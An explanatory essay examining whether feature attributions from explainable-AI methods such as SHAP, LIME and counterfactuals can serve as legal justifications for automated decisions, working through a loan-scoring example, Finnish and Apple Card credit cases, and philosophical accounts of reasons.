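# Whether explainable AI attributions can supply reasons for legal and policy decisions

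## What is the difference between explaining a decision and giving reasons for it?

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that develops methods for showing how a machine-learning model arrived at its outputs. One of its most common products is the feature attribution, a set of numbers that divides a model's output for one case among its inputs. Banks, employers and public offices use machine-learning models to make decisions about people, and the law often requires them to tell those people why. Whether a feature attribution can meet that requirement depends on whether "why" means the causes of the decision or the grounds for it.

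Suppose a loan applicant earns 30,000 euros a year, has drawn 60 per cent of her credit card limit, and has a four-year credit history. The bank runs these figures through a model and refuses her, and she writes to ask why. The bank could send a list showing how much each figure raised or lowered her score, including how many points her card balance took off. Or it could argue that it lends only to people whose estimated risk of default is below a set limit, that hers is above it, that the estimate has proved accurate for borrowers in her position, that the law permits the use of every figure that went into it, and that everyone else is held to the same limit. Both replies answer her question, but only the argument contains claims about whether the bank should have refused her.

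### What the bank's model does

A scoring model is a rule that turns facts about a person into a single number, which the lender compares with a cut-off. Lenders took up statistical scoring in the mid-twentieth century, partly to restrain credit managers whose "judgment" or "intuition" often rested on false assumptions about women and money, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). The simplest scoring model is a table of points that anyone can add up by hand. In machine learning, a program adjusts the model until its predictions fit the records of past borrowers, each labelled with whether the borrower repaid.

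Some models built this way are still easy to follow. Others, especially neural networks, combine so many inputs in so many ways that nobody can trace how one applicant's figures led to one score. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe these as black boxes, meaning that users can often see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow what happens in between. The term can be slightly misleading, since Zerilli (2022) points out in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that every calculation inside a neural network is mathematically well defined. But people still lack an account of what the parts contribute, in terms they could use to understand a particular decision.

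Attribution programs such as LIME and SHAP take a finished model and one applicant's data, test how the output changes as the inputs vary, and assign each input a share of the output. They run after the decision and can produce these shares for practically any model, including one that its own designers do not understand.

### Explanatory, motivating and normative reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* sets out the terms philosophers of action use for what people want when they ask for reasons. These terms are easiest to apply to a human decision-maker, so suppose a loan officer, rather than the model, turned the applicant down because the officer believed she had missed a payment last spring. She hadn't, but the credit bureau had copied another customer's record into her file.

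The missed payment was the officer's motivating reason, which is the consideration an agent acts on, as the agent sees it. A motivating reason can be false, as this one was. Because no payment was missed, a missed payment cannot explain the refusal. The explanation is that the file contained a stranger's record and the officer believed it. These facts are explanatory reasons, because they explain why something happened, whether or not they count in favour of it. The encyclopedia's example is Othello, who kills Desdemona over an infidelity that never took place. The supposed infidelity is his motivating reason and his belief in it explains the killing, but nothing justifies what he does.

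A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act and so helps to justify it. The applicant's card balance may be a normative reason for refusing her a loan, if people who have drawn 60 per cent of their limit default more often and a bank ought to avoid loans that its customers cannot repay. Normative reasons can also conflict. Four years of prompt payment would count in favour of lending to her, and whether the refusal was right depends on which reason is stronger. A feature attribution also gives inputs positive and negative values, but these show how far each input moved the score, whereas the weight of a normative reason is how far it ought to move the decision.

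One fact can fill all these roles at once. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, whom the encyclopedia quotes, holds that reasons differ in the questions they answer, not in kind. The encyclopedia gives the example of a tax on sugary drinks. If the government introduces the tax because it will reduce child obesity, the reason it acted on is also a good one. If ministers introduce it to raise the value of their own holdings in a maker of low-sugar drinks, there is still a good reason for the tax, but the government did not act on it. Similarly, an attribution may happen to pick out a normative reason. The card balance could be at the top of the applicant's list and also be what should matter most to the loan decision. But an input that should have had no bearing on the loan would appear in the list in the same form, as a name and a number.

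### What a justification adds

A justification is an argument that a decision was permitted and right under the rules and values that govern it. Lawyers distinguish justification from explanation in much the same way. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which deals with reason-giving in law, says that an explanation identifies the main factors that led to a decision, while a justification also shows why the decision was "right" and "just". On this account, an explanation is part of a justification, which is partly why people so easily confuse the two.

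*Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what institutions should record about their decisions, uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme for breaking an argument into parts. In this scheme, an argument has a claim, data offered for the claim, a warrant that licenses the step from data to claim, backing for the warrant, a qualifier, and the conditions under which the claim would fail. In the bank's argument, the claim is that the bank was right to refuse the loan. The applicant's figures and her score are the data, the risk limit is the warrant, and the bank's legal authority to set such a limit is the backing. A feature attribution adds detail about how the figures produced the score, but it contains no warrant.

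That gap matters when she wants to contest the decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) observes that people challenge a reason by questioning whether it is valid or by pointing to other reasons that override it. The applicant can challenge the bank's argument in either way. She can say that the limit makes no sense for a loan as small as hers, or that her payment record outweighs her card balance. If she has only the list of numbers, she can dispute the figures and the arithmetic, but to object to anything else she must first work out for herself what rule the bank was supposed to be following.

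Confusingly, the word "justification" has other uses in this literature. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports a narrow technical use, in which a justification answers why anyone should believe that a prediction is correct. A correct prediction is not enough to justify a refusal, since a lender may predict accurately from facts that the law forbids it to use. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use the word for the defence of a model as a whole, which concerns whether it is reliable and fair enough for anyone to use on a population. Justifying a single refusal usually depends on such a defence, but applicants ask about their own cases. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, distinguish how a system produced an outcome from why the outcome is right, and argue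 that descriptive explanations do not directly address the second.

### Explained but unlawful, lawful but unexplained

An explanation can be complete and still fail to justify a decision, as a Finnish case shows. In July 2015, the lender Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man in his thirties who was trying to buy building materials online. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that when he asked the company to justify the refusal, it first replied that it owed him no justification. It later said that it had relied on a statistical credit rating, which explained the refusal but did not justify it.

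The country's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman then spent more than a year on the case. The man had no record of payment defaults, and nobody had asked about his income. The scoring system had given him points for his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue, according to how common bad credit records were in each group. Men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

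The attribution could hardly have been clearer, since each input had its points and the investigators knew which inputs had made the difference. Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* records that in 2018 the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited the practice as direct multiple discrimination and set a conditional fine of 100,000 euros. The points were evidence against the lender. To excuse the decision, it would have needed a legal justification, which no list of points contains. FIN-FSA, the Finnish financial supervisor, has told banks that they may use a prohibited ground in a credit decision only where a justification based on law applies.

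The lender's failure to explain its decisions was a separate matter, which the Data Protection Ombudsman handled. *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board, reports that the Ombudsman ordered the company to tell a complainant about the logic of its automated decisions and their consequences. Some lenders still neglect the question the Tribunal raised. In a thematic review described in April 2026, FIN-FSA found that some credit institutions had never assessed whether the criteria in their scoring models were lawful under equality legislation.

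In the Apple Card case in New York, by contrast, the bank could identify lawful factors behind its decisions but had not told the customers who complained. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the card's issuer, Goldman Sachs, had offered him a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although the couple filed joint tax returns, and that a customer service agent could not explain the difference. The New York State Department of Financial Services analysed the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. For each person who had complained to the department, the bank could identify the factors behind the decision, such as credit score, debts or missed payments, and none was an unlawful basis. Federal law required the bank to explain a refusal of credit but not the size of a credit limit.

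The case supports only the conclusion that a decision can be lawful even when the person it affects does not know what produced it. The bank could explain its decisions once a regulator asked, and the Department warned that its findings did not prove that access to credit was equal.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, go further and argue that a decision can be justified even if nobody can explain it. Their example is paracetamol, which doctors are right to prescribe even though they do not fully understand how it relieves pain, because medicines are tested and overseen by institutions. They also argue that a decision can be easy to explain but unjustified, as it would be under a simple, transparent system for allocating donor organs that marked patients down for driving a red sports car.

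The sports car example is convincing, but the medicine example is a weaker parallel to the loan applicant's situation. Trials show that a drug works across many patients, and a bank could likewise show that its model predicts well across many borrowers. But the applicant could not learn from that record whether a stranger's missed payment was in her file.

### What a refused person may want

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that an explanation should help a person understand a decision, give her grounds to contest it, or tell her what to change to get a better result in future. They recommended counterfactual explanations, which state what change in the inputs would have produced a different decision, and thought these could do all three. In their example, a bank tells a loan applicant with an income of £30,000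 that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000.

Later work distinguishes these purposes. Recourse is what a person can change to get a better decision next time. For the loan applicant, it might mean paying down her card. After the New York complaints, Goldman Sachs and Apple ran a recourse scheme that gave rejected customers step-by-step instructions, such as to reduce their debts and pay on time. By March 2021, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had obtained the card. Contestation means challenging a past decision as mistaken or unlawful in order to have it reversed. A customer whom the bank had refused because of somebody else's debts would need to contest the decision, since instructions to borrow less would not help her.

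Huang and Grote describe recourse as cooperative, because the person accepts the decision and wants to meet the model's criteria next time. Contestation is adversarial, because the person suspects that something went wrong and the institution may prefer that she not find it. She needs enough information to oblige the institution to open a review, even if it is not enough to overturn the decision.

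Advice and complaints also tend to call for different facts. Advice has to concern something a person can change, whereas the traits that the law forbids a lender to consider are mostly hard to change. The Finnish customer would have got his credit if he had been a woman, which was useless to him as advice but decisive for his complaint. Some facts can serve both purposes, since an applicant may be able to lower her card balance and the bank may also have got it wrong. Still, a lender can send every rejected customer sound advice without giving any of them the means to show that it made a mistake.

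### Two answers

*Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a philosophical study of what AI outputs mean, holds that someone whom an AI system rates as high risk is entitled to a justification of that rating. The question is whether feature attributions can supply that justification, or at least reasons that a person, court or agency could use to build one.

Some philosophers think attributions, or explanations much like them, can serve as reasons. Baum and colleagues imagine a personnel manager whose software rejects a candidate he favours. If he could see which information the software had relied on, he could compare it with his own reasons and judge which of them was mistaken. They call that information the system's motivating reasons, in a deliberately loose sense that doesn't require the system to be aware of them. Zerilli argues that an explanation can often be enough for assessing whether a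 decision is justified if it tracks how the system behaves and roughly resembles the way people explain one another's actions. He argues that it need not accurately describe the system's internal workings.

Others reply that attributions are the wrong kind of thing to serve as reasons. Graff (2025) argues in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* that they are better understood as something like causal explanations, and that calling them reasons invites false expectations and perhaps too much reliance on the system. Babic and colleagues consider a patient, Tom, who asks why an algorithm has placed him low in the queue for a kidney. They argue that an attribution fails him in two ways. It is an approximation computed afterwards, so it does not reveal why the system ranked him low. The procedure that generates it also does not reliably track anything of moral importance, so it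 does not show that his place in the queue is fair.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because even on the favourable view someone must still use the attribution to compare what influenced the model's output with what should have influenced it. The attribution's usefulness therefore depends largely on how accurate its numbers are and whether the person who receives them has a standard to judge them by.

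## How is a feature attribution calculated, and what does the number claim?

Suppose the bank uses a points rule that starts everyone at 400. The rule adds 4 points for every thousand euros of income and 5 for every year of credit history, and subtracts 3 for every per cent of the card limit in use. It subtracts another 60 if card use is above 50 per cent and the credit history is shorter than five years. The bank lends to anyone who scores 450 or more.

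With her income of 30,000 euros, card use of 60 per cent and four years of history, the applicant scores 400 + 120 − 180 + 20 − 60 = 300. This rule is a good test case because anyone can understand it without software and check an attribution method's output against it.

An attribution method needs a baseline, which is the case or population it compares her with, and a way of dividing joint effects. The points read directly from the rule, 120 for income, −180 for card use and 20 for history, are not enough on their own. The 120 points compare her with someone who earns nothing, and she is unlikely to care about that comparison. The 60-point penalty applies only when heavy card use and a short history occur together, so it is hard to assign to either one.

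### The Shapley value

The best-known way to divide joint effects comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's share is the average amount by which profit rises when she joins each possible group of her colleagues. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, treats a model's inputs as the employees and its output as the profit.

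The bank's rule cannot run without an income, so an input cannot simply be absent in the way an employee can. The simplest solution is to replace each absent input with its baseline value. Suppose the baseline is the average applicant, who earns 40,000 euros, uses 40 per cent of the limit, has ten years of history and scores 490. The program then scores every combination of the applicant's values and the average applicant's values.

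| Inputs taken from the applicant | Income (thousands), card use (%), history (years) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40, 40, 10 | 490 |
| Income | 30, 40, 10 | 450 |
| Card use | 40, 60, 10 | 430 |
| History | 40, 40, 4 | 460 |
| Income and card use | 30, 60, 10 | 390 |
| Income and history | 30, 40, 4 | 420 |
| Card use and history | 40, 60, 4 | 340 |
| All three | 30, 60, 4 | 300 |

The Shapley formula turns these eight scores into an attribution for each input *i*:

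$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the set of inputs, and *n* is the number of inputs, here three. *S* is a group of inputs, not including *i*, that already have the applicant's values, and |*S*| is its size. *v*(*S*) is the score in the table for *S*, so the square bracket is the change in score when input *i* switches from the baseline's value to the applicant's. The sum runs over every possible *S*.

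The fraction is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the members of *S* switch before *i* if the inputs switch one at a time in a random order. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1. With three inputs, the weight is 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each group of one and 1/3 for the group of two.

Switching card use first, or after income alone, lowers the score by 60 points (490 to 430 and 450 to 390). Switching it after history alone, or after both, lowers the score by 120 points (460 to 340 and 420 to 300). The weighted average is −20 − 10 − 20 − 40 = −90. The same calculation gives −60 for history and −40 for income. The three attributions sum to −190, the gap between her score and the baseline's.

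These numbers include the penalty. Without it, card use would get −60 (3 points for each of 20 per cent) and history −30 (5 points for each of six years). Whichever of the two switches second triggers the penalty and is assigned all 60 points. Each comes second in half of the possible orders, so averaging over the orders gives each another −30.

The argument for sharing it equally is that the Shapley value is the only division that meets four conditions. The attributions must add up to the whole gap, inputs that make the same difference to every group must get the same amount, and an input that never makes a difference must get nothing. The fourth condition, additivity, is that when two games are added together, each player's share in the combined game must equal the sum of its shares in the two. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations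 as feature importance measures*, note that game theorists have called this condition "mathematically convenient", and they doubt that it suits models whose inputs interact. In their example, a model multiplies together independent inputs that each average zero, and every input gets an equal share of the output even if one value is far larger than the rest.

The equal split is a sensible one for the bank's rule, but a credit manager could reasonably assign all 60 points to card use, on the grounds that heavy use is the real worry and a short history only makes it worse. The rule is consistent with both views. The equal split comes from the conditions that Shapley chose, so it is not evidence of the bank's thinking.

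### The same refusal against another baseline

She might prefer to know how she differs from people who got the loan. Suppose the average approved applicant earns 55,000 euros, uses 45 per cent of their credit limit and has twelve years of credit history, which gives a score of 545.

| | Against the average applicant (490) | Against the average approved applicant (545) |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −40 | −100 |
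| Card use | −90 | −75 |
| History | −60 | −70 |
| Total | −190 | −245 |

Income has gone from the smallest item to the largest. A letter that named only the main factor would list her card balance in one case and her salary in the other, although neither the rule nor the applicant has changed. Both sets of numbers are correct, but they are measured against different baselines, and a person who receives the numbers without the baseline cannot tell which comparison the bank chose.

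Some baselines are worse than others. Chen and colleagues describe two versions of a model that make identical predictions but code sex differently. Against a baseline of zeros, being male gets an attribution of 0 when men are coded as 0, and −10 when men are coded as 1. Someone looking for sex discrimination would get opposite impressions depending on the coding. Using an average as the baseline avoids this problem, but *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tabular data rarely contain a neutral reference point, and that moving from zero to the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attributions. This matters to lenders. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) analyse a US bank's proposed procedure for using baseline Shapley values to choose the reasons in its refusal notices.

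A common remedy is to compare the applicant with many real borrowers and average the results. The result no longer depends on one invented person, but someone must still choose whether to draw the borrowers from all applicants or only the approved ones. The starting point also becomes the group's average score, and Kumar and colleagues object that the data may contain no one with that score.

Averaging also introduces some chance. Three inputs make eight mixtures, but thirty make more than a billion, so the software usually has to estimate the average. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) explains that the Shapley value is unique once the model, the case and the treatment of absent inputs are fixed, but that SHAP approximates it from a sample of background cases. Two runs with different samples can therefore give the same applicant somewhat different numbers.

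In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey these methods, conclude that none is free of assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. On their view, dependence on a baseline is not a defect as long as the baseline is reported next to the numbers. That seems right for research papers. A lender that followed the checklist would be more open about its choice of baseline, but it would still have to decide which comparison a rejected customer ought to get.

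### What LIME and counterfactuals report

LIME makes up many applicants who differ a little from the real one, runs them through the model, and fits a straight-line formula to their scores, giving the closest ones the most weight. The coefficients of that formula are the explanation. The bank's rule is already a straight line very close to this applicant, so LIME would find 4 points per thousand euros, −3 per percentage point of card use and 5 per year of history. It would miss the penalty because all her near neighbours incur it too.

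A wider neighbourhood gives a different slope. With her income and card use held fixed, the rule gives 295 points for three years of history and 365 for five, so a line through those two scores rises by 35 points a year. A line through the scores for no history and for eight years rises by 12.5 points a year. LIME's result depends on the width of the neighbourhood much as the Shapley value depends on the baseline, and a customer would find the width just as hard to guess.

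A program finds a counterfactual by searching for changes to the inputs that would reverse the decision. If the applicant had used 30 per cent of her limit, she would have scored 400 + 120 − 90 + 20 = 450 and got the loan. The lower balance would have added 90 points and removed the 60-point penalty.

That is a definite claim that anyone with access to the rule can check, and it needs no baseline. But it is one of many such claims. An income of 67,500 euros would also have brought approval, as would 22 years of credit history. Programs usually look for the smallest change, which depends on how they measure size. If a thousand euros, one per cent of the limit and one year all count as equal steps, the nearest approved applicant earns 37,200 euros, uses 54.6 per cent of the limit and has 13 years of history. But for most people, paying down a card is far easier than acquiring nine more years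 of history. Even a change chosen with that in mind is calculated by taking the 450-point bar as given, which limits its use to someone who thinks the refusal was wrong.

The counterfactual also shows how easily one can misread the Shapley numbers. If she cut her balance to the average applicant's 40 per cent, she would gain 120 points, not the 90 that "card use −90" might suggest, because she would escape the whole penalty and not just half of it. The bank would still refuse her at 420. When she is compared with the approved applicants, income is the main factor, yet a rise to their average of 55,000 euros would bring her only to 400. The general reason, according to Kumar and colleagues, is that a Shapley value averages many differences, and the effect of changing one input is just one of them.

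### Inputs that move together

So far the program has mixed the two people's values freely. Real inputs tend to be correlated, so the program's designer has to decide whether the mixtures should preserve those correlations.

Suppose the bank's file also contains the applicant's age, 22, which the scoring rule never reads. One option is to fill in absent inputs from the general population regardless of the known inputs, which breaks the correlation between them. Researchers call the results marginal or interventional Shapley values. Age then gets exactly zero, as one would hope. But some of the resulting combinations will be absurd, such as a 22-year-old with ten years of credit history, who would have started borrowing at 12. A simple rule can still score such an applicant, but a machine-learning model whose training data included no one similar can only extrapolate, and its guesses still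 enter the attribution. Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who exploited this by building models that discriminated against realistic applicants but behaved well on the artificial combinations, so that the explanations looked fair.

The other option is to keep the correlation and fill in absent inputs only from people who resemble the applicant in the known ones. This gives conditional, or observational, Shapley values. Under this method, age can get credit even though the rule ignores it. Suppose that age tracks history perfectly and, leaving the penalty aside, that having four years of history instead of ten lowers her score by 30 points. Fixing her age at 22 then limits the comparison to people with the same short history, so the expected score drops by 30 before history enters the calculation. Whichever of the two inputs comes first gets the full −30, so on average each gets −15.

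The same thing happens with real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. They left body mass index out of the model, but the conditional attributions still gave it importance because it varies with the inputs the model does use.

Kumar and colleagues think both options are bad, and they raise a further problem with the conditional one. If a data set contains an exact copy of an input, counting the copy as a separate input changes the attributions of all the others, even though the predictions stay the same. They imagine a harmless-looking input that perfectly matches a sensitive trait. Two auditors checking effectively the same model for fairness would then get different numbers if one listed both inputs and the other listed only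 one.

A 2020 paper by Chen and colleagues, including both creators of SHAP, partly replies to this criticism. They argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. Marginal values are "true to the model" and suit a loan applicant who wants to know what drove her score. A scientist who wants to know which genes are associated with a disease, regardless of the model, is better served by conditional values, which are "true to the data."

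To test the idea on loans, they trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They then set each applicant's inputs to the average one by one, starting with the input that had the largest attribution. The predicted odds of default fell much faster when they followed the marginal values. This result was close to inevitable, because logistic regression is linear on the scale they used, and in a linear model the marginal value is exactly the change that comes from setting an input to its average. The test supports the distinction they draw, but it provides little evidence about how SHAP performs on the complicated models that people most want explained.

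In the 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues add that correlated inputs cause problems for explanation methods generally, and even for the coefficients of an ordinary regression. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) goes further, proving that when inputs are collinear, meaning that they move closely together, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at the same time. In 68 per cent of 77 public data sets, the input that SHAP ranked first did not stay first. Lenders' data contain many inputs that move together, such as balances, limits and missed payments, so the top few factors listed in a notice may depend on small differences between near-duplicates.

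The defenders seem to be right that marginal values better answer the applicant's own question, since a bank cannot sensibly blame her age if its rule never uses age. A lawyer who suspects that credit history is a proxy for age would learn more from conditional values.

### Whether an attribution predicts the model's behaviour

The attribution "card use −90" does not establish that using less of the limit would help, though readers will probably assume it does. Using less would help under the bank's current rule, but the program calculated the attribution by trying card use only at 60 and 40 per cent. Suppose the bank now takes another 100 points off everyone between 41 and 59 per cent. None of the eight scores in the table changes, so every attribution stays the same. But if the applicant cut her card use to 55 per cent, her score would fall from 300 to 215.

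*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proves that the problem is general. Its theorem covers any method with two properties. First, the attributions must add up to the gap from the baseline. Second, if a model only adds up separate effects, each input's attribution must depend only on that input's effect. Both SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method popular for neural networks, have these properties.

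A user may want to tell from the attribution which of two things the model does near a given person, such as whether her score rises or falls with card use. Whatever test the user applies, its guaranteed chance of detecting a behaviour that is present is no higher than its worst-case chance of reporting one that is absent, so its worst-case performance is no better than a coin toss.

The theorem requires the baseline to include cases outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, which it nearly always does. The family of possible models must also be flexible enough to behave one way near the person and another way further off, as neural networks of reasonable size are. Linear models lack this flexibility, and attributions recover their behaviour correctly. The theorem shows only that the user cannot rule out a misleading case, so most real credit models could still be well behaved.

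Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the theorem's bad cases arise in practice. They trained small neural networks on five tables of data, one of them about credit approvals, and larger networks on three sets of images. They then checked how well attributions showed whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing on nearly every task. On the tables, LIME and the model's plain slope sometimes did much better, probably because those networks were fairly simple. The credit data date from the 1980s and the tests used only 20 cases per network, so the results do not establish how well these methods work on the models banks use today. Still, they give no reason to expect that ordinary training prevents the theorem's bad cases.

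They recommend deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model directly, many times. They estimate that about 20,000 queries would be enough to find out, with over 90 per cent sensitivity, whether a smooth model responds to a group of ten inputs. A bank could run these queries in moments. The rejected applicant has no access to the model, so she would have to rely on the bank or a regulator to run them.

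In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) argue that counterfactuals, too, can be uninformative. They call an explanation informative if it lets the recipient rule out something about how the model treats other cases, beyond what the decision alone reveals. For decision trees, which sort people by a series of yes-or-no questions, SHAP is uninformative if the series can be arbitrarily long, no matter how many explanations one collects. A counterfactual would be informative if it were certain to be the nearest one. In practice, search programs return a nearby point without guaranteeing that it is the nearest, so approval at 30 per cent card use does not rule out refusal at 29 per cent.

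Attributions can be informative when the recipient knows that the model is simple, as SHAP is for trees of limited depth. Günther and colleagues recommend sending further information about the model along with explanations. The applicant's bank could do this in one sentence, by telling her that under its rule a lower card balance never reduces anyone's score. This would make the attribution much safer to act on.

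### What the number asserts

"Card use −90" means that this rule scores her 190 points below the average applicant, and that card use accounts for 90 of those points when its effect is averaged over every order in which the inputs could be switched. This is a claim about a difference from a baseline within one model. Even as a description of that model, the number can be wrong if the software estimates it badly, and researchers disagree about how to test for that.

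A feature attribution does not identify causes in the world. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) observe in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* that most explanation methods are non-causal. Calculating marginal Shapley values does involve a kind of intervention, but it changes the model's inputs, not the applicant's finances. If an applicant pays off her credit card with money borrowed from her brother, her score will go up, but she will owe as much as before and may be no more likely to repay the bank.

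A large attribution also doesn't show that an input is related to whether an applicant will repay. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals all give weight to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but help a model correct its other inputs. For example, people run up their cards in December, so a model might use the month of application to discount seasonal balances, even if December applicants repay as reliably as anyone else. The month would then count against some customers in their lists of attributions, and they might reasonably conclude that the bank considers people who apply in summer less likely to repay.

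The number also doesn't show whether the bank was permitted to use the input. The applicant's age gets zero if the program breaks the correlation between age and credit history, and −15, in the simplified case, if the program keeps it. A court asking whether the bank had discriminated by age could therefore get either answer from the same rule. It would first have to decide whether the law forbids only the use of age itself or also reliance on factors correlated with age, and the Shapley formula cannot settle that.

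## Can a model's output be said to rest on reasons?

If the bank's software has calculated correctly, "card use −90" is a true statement about how the scoring rule treats the applicant. In casual speech, people often go further and call heavy card use the model's reason for scoring her low, in the same way that the missed payment was the loan officer's reason for turning her down. If they are right to do so, an attribution is already a kind of reason, and a customer or a court could criticise it as they would criticise the officer's.

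### Treating the model as a reasoner

Zerilli defends the step with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. One could predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program code, but it is far quicker to treat the computer as a player who knows the rules, can see the board and wants to win. On Dennett's view, if treating a thing this way makes its behaviour much easier to predict, one may simply say that it has beliefs and desires.

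Zerilli's main example is a neural network that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending from 80 facts about each of them. He treats as the network's beliefs both those facts and the generalisations it learned in training, for instance that a prisoner over 21 whose offence rates above 8 for seriousness is high risk. Someone who knew that the network followed a few such rules could predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old with a single offence, rated 7, would be scored as low risk. He gives the network only one desire, to assign the scores, which he concedes is rather trivial. He claims only that the facts and generalisations play the same role in interpreting a network as beliefs do in interpreting a person, not that networks literally believe anything.

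On this account, an explanation must be short enough to understand and must predict the model's behaviour significantly better than chance. An explanation that does both will often be all that anyone needs to assess the decision. For example, researchers applied LIME to a network that told wolves from huskies and found that the network relied on snow in the background, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. Snow is not a feature of wolves, so one can dismiss the classification as unjustified without knowing anything else about the network.

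Baum and colleagues reach a similar view from a concern about blame. In their example, a personnel manager named Herbert rejects an applicant, April, on the advice of a hiring system that is biased against Black women. They argue that if Herbert cannot discover the bias, he is not responsible for the discrimination, because he knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her. An explanation would put him in a position to know. They want the explanation to take the form of reasons because people usually settle disagreements by giving reasons, and they count any information the system relied on to produce its output as one of its motivating reasons.

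They also set a demanding standard for what Herbert must learn. He may dispute the facts the system used, or accept them and dispute how it used them. Suppose April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. The system might treat the bribe as cancelling the advantage of a Yale degree, as a separate mark against her, or as both. The counterfactual explanation that the system would have recommended her without the bribe fits all three.

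Feature attributions do no better by this standard. The bank's rule penalises heavy card use only when the credit history is short, so in Baum and colleagues' terms a long history would disable the penalty. The Shapley values split the 60 points between the two inputs but do not show that the inputs interact. Baum and colleagues describe LIME's output as only a starting point for extracting reasons. They also admit that their hiring system is unrealistically simple, and that a real one might go through no process resembling reasoning. People would then have to construct the reasons by interpreting the system's behaviour from outside.

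Zerilli's requirement of predictive accuracy is another obstacle. In the tests by Bilodeau and colleagues, SHAP did little better than random guessing at showing whether raising an input would raise the output, so attributions like these would not qualify as explanations on Zerilli's terms. Predictive accuracy can also be too weak a test. Zerilli considers a model that uses criminal history and age, both correlated with race, but not race itself. He says an explanation citing race would be somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicted the scores. Such an explanation might well alert a lawyer to a problem, but race would not be a consideration the model relied on, even in Baum and colleagues' loose sense.

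According to Zerilli, such explanations allow a person who already knows the standards of the field, such as fair sentencing or prudent lending, to judge the decision. He does not say that they justify anything by themselves. He also accepts that an explanation that doesn't mention beliefs would work just as well if it were equally short and predictive. That is a large concession, because it means the explanation is useful for its description of the model's behaviour, and we can describe that behaviour without calling anything a reason.

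### What it takes to act for a reason

Graff argues that the idea fails on both main kinds of philosophical account of motivating reasons. On causal or dispositional accounts, an agent's reasons depend on states that cause the act or dispose the agent to perform it. The loan officer believes that the applicant missed a payment and regards a missed payment as counting against a loan. Without this second state, which philosophers call a normative attitude, his belief would give him no motive to refuse her. Graff objects that it is unclear how a black-box model's internal states could ground such an attitude.

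On interpretative accounts, to give someone's reason is to show what made the act look good from that person's point of view. Whoever gives the explanation must then be able to answer further questions about the decision-maker accurately. For example, if a loan applicant asked why a missed payment mattered, the loan officer could say that it suggests trouble with repaying. If she asked why that mattered to him, he could say that the bank loses money on bad loans and that customers end up with debts they cannot clear. These answers make sense because he has concerns and beliefs that other people recognise. Graff argues that black-box models have no such concerns or beliefs, and that explanation methods cannot answer the further questions.

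One can test the argument on a human decision-maker. Suppose the loan officer is stricter in the hour before lunch. Hunger then helps explain some of his refusals, but it is not his reason for them, because he doesn't think his hunger counts against an applicant. If an analyst fitted a model to his past decisions and ran SHAP on it, SHAP would list the time of day beside income and card use, each with a number. Even if the list were accurate, it would not separate the officer's reasons from the other influences on him. The analyst would have to ask him which were his reasons. So an attribution omits what makes an influence a reason, even when the decision-maker certainly has reasons.

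A defender of Zerilli could reply that regarding a fact as counting against a loan just means being disposed to mark people down for it. The bank's rule meets that condition, but a thermostat that switches the heating on when the room is cold has the same kind of disposition, and Zerilli is willing to attribute goals to thermostats. The officer has other dispositions too. If the applicant shows him that she missed a payment only because her bank's computers had failed, he can stop holding it against her. If a colleague tells him that the law forbids him to consider something, he can leave it out from then on. The scoring rule will keep subtracting the same points until somebody rewrites it. Because this difference concerns what the officer and the rule can do, one can accept it without settling whether machines are conscious.

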